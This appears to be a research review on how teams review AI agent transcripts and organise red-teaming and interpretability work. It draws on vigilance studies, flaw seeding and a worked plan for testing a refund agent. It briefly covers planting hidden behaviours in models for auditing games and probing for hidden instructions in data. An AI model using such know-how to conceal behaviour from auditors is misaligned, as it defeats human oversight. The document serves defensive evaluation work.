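Flaws in 10 of 10,000 transcripts are a tenth as common as the cancers in the clinic. The closest evidence on targets this rare comes from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for banned items in X-rayed luggage. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed about 200 million searches. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science, players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer with the same 27% hit rate would find fewer than three of the ten flawed transcripts.

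That figure may be too pessimistic, since the players were not professionals and had 78 kinds of item to remember. The percentages also describe how often each kind of item appeared, not how often a bag contained anything illegal. If the ten flawed agent transcripts contain ten different flaws, each flaw appears in only 0.01% of the transcripts and could be even easier to miss.

People may miss rare targets partly because they get bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people looked for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some people and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about something else. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the increase in misses when the T was rare.

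If this is right, rare flaws and long shifts harm attention partly in the same way. But the researchers observed mind wandering without controlling it, so they can't be sure it caused the misses. Mind wandering also can't easily explain every effect of rarity. People took longer to answer "absent" when their minds wandered, yet those searching for rare targets answered "absent" faster than the others.

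### After the first find

Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that someone who finds one abnormality in an image is more likely to miss a second. They called this satisfaction of search because they assumed the radiologist felt satisfied and stopped looking. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of this research by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), reports that such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiology error.

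About 30 years passed before anyone tested the explanation that radiologists stop searching after their first find. Kevin Berbaum's team timed radiologists as they read chest X-rays with one or several abnormalities. If the radiologists stopped at the first find, they should have finished sooner on the X-rays with several, but they spent the same time on both. A later team found shorter times for images with several abnormalities, but it limited readers to 30 seconds, and they ran out of time on more than 80% of the images.

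Psychologists then reproduced the effect with students and simple displays. Students who had found an easily visible T among Ls were more likely to miss a fainter one. Adamo and colleagues describe evidence for three explanations:

- People do sometimes stop too soon. They rarely quit immediately after a find, but those who searched for less time afterwards missed more second targets.
- People look for more of what they have just found. In simulated baggage screening, they missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, though they still missed some when the two were identical.
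- The first target continues to occupy memory and attention. People missed fewer second targets when the first disappeared from the display after they had found it.

The evidence on stopping early is still mixed. The most recent study, *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026), reports signs of it among people looking for faint happy and angry faces hidden in photographs of natural scenes.

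A trajectory probably gives readers more opportunity to stop early than an X-ray does. A radiologist can see the whole image at once, but a reviewer who stops at step 4 of the refund run never reads step 8. Investigators who have to name only the earliest mistake, as in some studies of failed agent runs, have little reason to look for later ones. Someone who has just found the missing euros may also start looking for other currency errors and pay less attention to dates. As a simple precaution, reviewers could record the first flaw, hide the step that contains it and read the rest again. The experiment with disappearing targets supports this only weakly, because it used letters on a screen.

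### Strain among red-teamers

Reviewing refund reports may be boring but is unlikely to be upsetting. Red-teamers, however, often have to provoke abuse and sometimes play the abuser. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that this interaction can cause distinct kinds of psychological harm, and that employers should treat red-teamers' mental health as a workplace safety issue. They look for safeguards in jobs with similar demands, including content moderation, conflict photography, acting and therapy.

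*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* studied 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans stereotype as inferior. They filled in questionnaires before and after spending 45 minutes getting a language model to express that stereotype.

| Measure | Change | Size, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
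| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | – |

Five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers. One reported a pounding heart and found themselves accepting the model's insults instead of contesting them. Others felt hurt, ashamed or drained. Participants who found the task more frustrating tended to have a larger rise in negative feelings (correlation of 0.54).

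Yet 14 of the 20 participants said the session was too short, and some were disappointed that they couldn't continue. Participants also reported feeling more empowered and in control, because they saw themselves as protecting others from harmful AI. Excluding people from this work to spare them distress would also deprive them of these benefits.

The researchers turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, watched participants for distress during the session, offered them a five-minute breathing exercise afterwards, and gave them access to free counselling for a week. Every participant received the same protections, so we can't tell from the study which ones helped. The study also had no comparison group and followed people for only one session. Professional red-teamers may do this work for months, and they may become hardened to it or worn down by it.

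Strain could also affect what red-teamers find, though the study did not test this. A red-teamer who feels attacked may stop pushing before finding the model's worst behaviour, much as practitioners in the study by Deng and colleagues held back when they wrote as themselves.

### Which remedies work?

Many attempts to make people better at finding rare targets have failed. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) review several of them before testing one of their own:

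| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Make people wait before they can answer | Did not eliminate the effect |
| Show people which areas they have not looked at | No more thorough search, and no smaller effect |
| Record people on video | Better detection overall, but no smaller effect |
| Show half of the items at a time | No smaller effect |
| Have two people search | Helped in one study but not in another |
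| Add a short series with many targets, and give feedback on it | Fewer misses |

The last of these was one of seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that it was the only one to improve detection, and that it also increased false alarms.

Becker and colleagues instead scattered known targets among the real searches and told people afterwards where each one had been. Airports do something similar when they insert images of fake weapons into scans of passengers' bags. In one experiment with 32 students, the detection rate for real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that the students looked sooner at items resembling the most frequently inserted target, but didn't examine more items.

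People got better at finding only the kinds of target that the researchers inserted. In another experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os, but for some of them the researchers inserted only one of the two letters. Those people got no better at finding the other letter. If a team planted only currency errors in its transcripts, its reviewers would probably get no better at noticing wrong dates.

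The number of inserted targets could also be a problem. Becker and colleagues inserted one for every five real searches in their first experiment. At that rate, the team with 10,000 transcripts would have to prepare 2,000 flawed ones and pay people to read them. A much smaller number might not change what reviewers expect.

A small number of planted flawed transcripts would still help the team measure what its reviewers miss. Evans and colleagues suggest the same use in mammography. Suppose the team plants 20 flawed transcripts, and the reviewers find 14 of them and 7 real flaws. If they also find 70% of the real flaws, there are about 10 real flaws in total. With only 20 planted transcripts, the reviewers' true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%, so the total could be about 8 to 15. The estimate also depends on the planted flaws being as hard to spot as the real ones.

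Changing the question can also help. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments in which people had to pick the item most similar to the target, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the rare-target effect. But as Becker and colleagues point out, people using this method pick an item every time, and when another team asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target, the effect returned. A reviewer could name the most doubtful step in every transcript, but someone would then have to judge whether each of those 10,000 steps was really flawed.

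The results for pairs are mixed, so a second reader is not a reliable safeguard. Two reviewers who have both learned to expect no flaws are likely to dismiss the same doubtful cases.

Breaks and rotation between tasks make sense under most theories of the vigilance decline. Rest would help if attention has been depleted, and a new task would help if the person is bored. The performance of Mackworth's observers fell most in the first half hour, so a break after two hours would probably come too late for someone doing similar monitoring. Becker and colleagues suggest inserting targets to see when a person's performance dips and they need a break. A team reviewing agents could do this by comparing how many planted flaws each reviewer catches early and late in a session.

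## How should red-teaming and interpretability work be organised?

A team that plants flaws to test its reviewers has to decide who prepares the flaws, who searches for them, and when people compare notes. No experiment seems to have compared whole procedures for probing agents, so a team has to assemble its own from findings about the individual parts. Many of those findings come from studies of ordinary software.

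### Working in sessions

Session-based test management keeps track of exploratory testers without giving them scripts. Bach (2000), in *Session-Based Test Management*, describes how two brothers, Jonathan and James Bach, developed it while leading a test team. They wanted orderly reports from testers who were following hunches and changing plans every day. The method has four steps:

1. The tester takes a charter, a short statement of what to test or which problems to look for.
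2. They test for about 90 minutes without email, meetings or other interruptions.
3. They fill in a session sheet with their notes, the bugs they found, any open questions, and a rough estimate of how much time went on testing, investigating bugs and setting up.
4. They go through the sheet with the test manager in a short debriefing, which covers what happened, what they achieved, what got in the way, what remains to be done and how they feel about it.

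In one session, the charter was to analyse the View menu of a map program. The tester found that zooming in made the program prompt for a CD that was already in the drive. On the session sheet, the tester also asked how to know which details should appear at each zoom level. Questions like this would be worth collecting when testing an agent, because they show the manager where testers lack an oracle, meaning a way to tell whether behaviour is correct.

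Counting sessions also helps with planning. Suppose a team can manage 200 sessions in four weeks, the product has 25 areas, and developers release two versions a week. The team can then give each area one session per version. Bach expected three sessions a day from each tester but got about two, because other work took up the rest of the time.

This is a practitioner's account with no comparison group, so it can't show that sessions help people find more bugs. Its most useful observation is that when the team tried dropping the debriefings, the sheets became poor and the statistics meaningless. Red-teamers' records would probably suffer without debriefings too, since most of those Inie and colleagues interviewed had no orderly system for keeping them. For an agent, the sheet should also give the model version and how many times the tester repeated each request.

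### Do checklists help?

A tester with a charter knows where to look but may still forget an important case, such as refunds paid as store credit. Poon, Tse and colleagues (2010) studied such omissions in *Contributions of tester experience and a checklist guideline*. They asked 16 practitioners, with almost 12 years' experience on average, to read specifications from three companies and list the properties that could affect each program's behaviour, along with the values each property could take. For the refund agent, one property would be currency, and its values might be dollars, euros and a mixture of both.

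The researchers then discussed each person's mistakes with them, gave them a checklist of common ones, and had them work on a specification they hadn't seen. People left out 21 relevant properties in the first round and 7 in the second.

The checklist can't explain the whole result. The participants had only just learned the method, so feedback and practice must have helped. One of the researchers also checked the lists, knowing what the team hoped to find.

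The practitioners left out fewer properties on average than 92 students in an earlier study, but they more often lumped together values that the program treated differently. A tester would make this mistake by listing "foreign currency" as a single value when the agent has an exchange rate for pounds but not for euros. Poon and colleagues suggest involving both experienced and inexperienced testers, because neither group did better in every respect.

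### Do assigned perspectives lead to different finds?

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads a document from a particular viewpoint, such as that of a user, designer or tester, and produces something that person would need. A reviewer reading as a tester, for example, works out which inputs to try. If each perspective reveals different defects, a mixed team should find more than a team whose members all read the same way.

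Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?*, tested this with 30 students, ten for each perspective. Each student read a description of either a cash machine or a parking garage system, and each description had about 30 known defects. The perspectives didn't differ significantly in how many defects people found, how quickly they found them or which ones they found. For each document, the students found 24 defects between them, and readers from all three perspectives found ten of those. Each perspective had only five readers per document, but the researchers' simulations suggested that their test could have detected fairly small differences.

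Regnell and colleagues also review nine earlier experiments on this technique and a related one that assigns each reviewer certain types of defect. Five favoured the assigned approach, two found no benefit, one had mixed results, and one compared two versions of the technique. One proposed explanation for some of the failed replications is that they took place in Europe and used a document about cruise control, which was less common in cars there. But the European study with mixed results found a benefit on the cruise-control document and none on the other, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

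*What do we know about perspective-based reading?* (Ciolkowski, 2009) combined the available experiments on requirements documents. Teams using perspective-based reading did better than teams without guidance but worse than teams with checklists. There were also strong signs of researcher bias, so even the advantage over unguided teams is uncertain.

For agents, this is a reason to choose people with different knowledge instead of assigning roles to people who all know the same things. An engineer playing an accountant still won't know how the shop records euro refunds.

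The earlier experiments also provide some evidence that reviewers should work alone before pooling results. In three of them, reviewers who met to merge their lists lost about as many defects as they added. Teams can still meet to share knowledge and set priorities, but reviewers should hand in their written lists first.

### Planting known flaws

Planting known flaws to measure a team's detection rate is called seeding. The earlier calculation with planted transcripts can be written as a formula:

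estimated total = real flaws found × (planted flaws / planted flaws found)

In an exercise from *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, testers find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 original ones, which gives an estimate of 300 original faults. Someone also has to remove the 27 planted faults still in the program.

What a team learns depends on where it plants the flaws. Planting them in transcripts tests how well people read the transcripts. Planting a defect in a copy of the agent's program tests whether red-teamers can provoke a failure. Training a hidden behaviour into a model, as in the auditing games, can test an interpretability team.

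Planted flaws mislead a team if they are easier or harder to find than real ones. *Is mutation an appropriate tool for testing experiments?* compared real faults in several programs with faults planted by hand and faults made by systematically altering the code. The systematically made faults resembled real ones, but the hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect.

Suppose a team finds 12 of an agent's 24 real flaws. If the planted flaws are harder to find than the real ones and the team finds only 30% of them, it will estimate that there are 40 real flaws. If the planted flaws are easier to find and the team finds 80% of them, it will estimate 15 and may stop too early.

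In tests with planted quirks, Sheshadri and colleagues found that language models were easier to audit when they had learned the quirk from artificial documents rather than from demonstrations. A team could therefore improve its measured detection rate just by changing how it trains the test model. Reusing real failures from earlier versions of the agent would probably give a fairer measure, although it would not represent new kinds of failure.

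### Reading a few runs, then counting across all of them

People who read only failed runs can easily blame something that is just as common in successful ones. Suppose a developer reads some of the refund agent's failures and notices two patterns. The agent often compares its total with the previous quarter's, and it often filters by currency. The developer then counts both patterns in 500 runs:

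| Pattern | In 100 failed runs | In 400 successful runs | Failure rate when present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares with the previous quarter | 80 | 320 | 20% |
| Filters by currency | 60 | 15 | 80% |

The comparison appears in most failures, but the agent fails 20% of the time with or without it. The filter is a much better lead, though it also appears in some successful runs, perhaps because those quarters had only dollar refunds.

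The system in *Insights Generator* automates this two-stage method. AI agents called scouts read a sample of runs and propose patterns. Other agents, called investigators, each look for one pattern across all the runs or a large subset and report it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.

The scouts also look for steps the agent failed to take. Because they can't search for missing text, they search for what an agent would have written if it had taken the step, then compare the runs that contain it with those that don't. To check for a missing currency conversion, a scout could search for phrases such as "converted at a rate of".

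One weakness is that the two stages can use the same runs. The instructions suggest that scouts sample 50 to 200 runs, but the main collections contained only 236 to 296. Many of the runs used to test a pattern may therefore be the ones in which scouts found it. A team can avoid this by counting patterns in runs that nobody has read.

The researchers evaluated the reports by giving them to professional engineers, who tried to improve an agent's scaffold. A comparison group received reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced with several subagents.

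| | Spreadsheet tasks | Long professional tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers per group | 6 | 8 |
| Time to improve the scaffold | 1.5 hours | 2 hours |
| Success rate before changes | 27.0% | 19.4% |
| After changes, with the Claude Code report | 43.2% | 18.4% |
| After changes, with the *Insights Generator* report | 57.4% | 20.5% |

The difference between the two reports was statistically significant for the spreadsheet tasks (p = 0.016) but not quite for the professional ones (p = 0.053). On the professional tasks, the better group improved on the original scaffold by only about 1.5 tasks out of 144.

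We can learn little about the two-stage method itself from the experiment, because the Claude Code system also divided its work between scouts and investigators. The experiment also had no group of engineers working without a report. In an automated version of the spreadsheet experiment, a coding agent that saw neither a report nor any runs raised the success rate from 41–44% to 78%. With the *Insights Generator* reports, it reached 84%, so most of the improvement didn't require a report.

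When the researchers removed the division between scouts and investigators, the number of professional tasks solved fell from 34 to 31, which could easily be due to chance. The argument for counting patterns across all runs is sound, but the practical benefit of doing so is still uncertain.

People may also find it hard to judge these reports by reading them. Twelve experts rated individual findings from both systems, and the average ratings were nearly identical, at 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The experts hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.10 on a measure where 0 means chance agreement.

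### Stating a prediction before looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers can separate forming an idea from testing it in much the same way. Before using a tool, they write down what they expect to see and what result would make them give up their explanation. Otherwise, they can interpret almost any result as support, like the data scientists who thought rearranged charts were as reasonable as correct ones.

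Suppose the refund agent drops the euro rows in 20 out of 100 runs, and a researcher thinks that a feature for exchange rates is responsible. They could write:

- **Prediction:** weakening the feature will reduce the number to about 5 out of 100.
- **Refuted if:** the agent still drops the rows in 13 or more out of 100 runs.
- **Comparison:** weakening an unrelated feature by the same amount will leave the number near 20.

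If weakening the feature has no effect, the chance of seeing 12 or fewer is only about 3%. The comparison is also needed because weakening any feature might confuse the agent so much that it stops filtering, and then a drop would not show that exchange rates matter.

The evidence for writing predictions down comes mainly from research on confirmation bias, so applying it to interpretability is an inference. But individual cases show how useful a clear test can be. In one, Claude still answered in Russian after "vodka" was changed to "champagne", so the word "vodka" wasn't needed to cause the switch to Russian.

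### A plan for six people and two weeks

Suppose six people have ten working days to examine the refund agent. One of them coordinates the work, plants the flaws and runs the debriefings, but doesn't search. The other five are an accountant, a database developer, an experienced red-teamer, an interpretability researcher and someone new to testing. Each of these five does two 90-minute sessions a day for eight days, for a total of 80 sessions, or 120 hours.

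| Days | Work | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Each person works alone, with one session a day provoking failures and one reading runs | 40 |
| 5 | The coordinator merges the lists, and the group chooses five explanations to test | 0 |
| 6–7 | The team counts patterns across 500 new runs | 20 |
| 8–9 | The team tries to refute the five explanations | 20 |
| 10 | The team writes its report | 0 |

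During the first four days, the searchers rotate through four charters: currencies, dates, refund statuses, and instructions hidden in the data. They all read the same 40 runs, including ten with a planted flaw. This gives them nine minutes per run, which would be far too short for a long research task. Alternating between tasks, with breaks between sessions, should help them stay attentive.

By day 5, the readers have found 18 real flaws, five of which appear on only one person's list. Capture-recapture gives an estimated total of 22. But the readers found only six of the ten planted flaws, which gives an estimate of 18 × 10/6, or 30. The estimates may differ because the readers share blind spots or because the planted flaws are unusually hard to find. With only ten planted flaws, the second estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 69. The team should report both figures as rough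 estimates.

On days 8 and 9, each explanation gets four sessions from people who didn't propose it. They begin with the best argument against it and write down what would refute it. The team reserves a quarter of its sessions for this work, but no study described here establishes the right share.

The report should include the full instructions and charters, the hours worked, the model version, and the number of runs. It should also say how much the searchers' lists overlapped, how many planted flaws they found, and which explanations failed. Feffer and colleagues argue that results can't be interpreted without the instructions that produced them, and call risk coverage "a design decision rather than a discovery". For example, none of this plan's charters covers leaks of customer data.

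The evidence for the plan's main elements is uneven:

| Element | Evidence from AI systems | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions and debriefings | Interviews showing that red-teamers keep poor records | Bach's account of one software team |
| Checklists for writing charters | None described here | Poon and colleagues' study, which also gave feedback |
| People with different knowledge | Mostly indirect | Experiments on software testing and spreadsheet checking |
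| Working alone before pooling | None described here | Three experiments on inspection meetings |
| Planted flaws | Auditing games and benchmarks | Studies of software faults and mammography |
| Counting across all runs | *Insights Generator*, which doesn't isolate the benefit | The general logic of comparing groups |
| Trying to refute explanations | Individual interpretability cases | Research on confirmation bias |
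| Publishing the instructions | Simulations with AI attackers | Research on how framing affects people |

### What the plan gives up

Charters can make people less likely to notice windfall failures, which made up about a fifth of the failures in the field study by Itkonen and colleagues. Bach therefore lets testers leave their charter when they come across something important. If they spend nearly the whole session on it, the manager rewrites the charter to match and saves the original for another session. The refund team could also give each person one early session without a charter.

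When five people read the same runs, a team can measure how much their findings overlap, but it covers fewer runs. Suppose a flaw appears in 2% of runs, and each reader has an independent 50% chance of noticing it in any affected run they read. If all five read the same 40 runs, they have about a 54% chance of finding it. If they divide 200 different runs among themselves, the chance is about 87%, but they can't use overlap to estimate what they missed. A team that mainly wants to find rare flaws should have everyone read a small common set and divide the rest.

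People who work separately may also repeat each other's mistakes or waste time learning the same facts. The coordinator can reduce this by teaching everyone, on the first morning, how the shop and the agent work. Each person can still keep suspected flaws private until day 5, unless one is dangerous enough to need immediate attention.

Automated tools can do much of the repetitive work. They could run each tester's idea overnight with different quarters and currencies, then label the 500 runs on days 6 and 7. An *Insights Generator* analysis cost about $44 and took 48 minutes on two benchmarks, but cost about $174 on the long professional tasks. People would still have to choose the tests, supply the correct answers and check a sample of the runs the tools label as sound.

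If the tool labels 400 runs as sound and people find nothing wrong in a random sample of 40, up to about 30 of the 400 could still be flawed under the 3/*n* limit.
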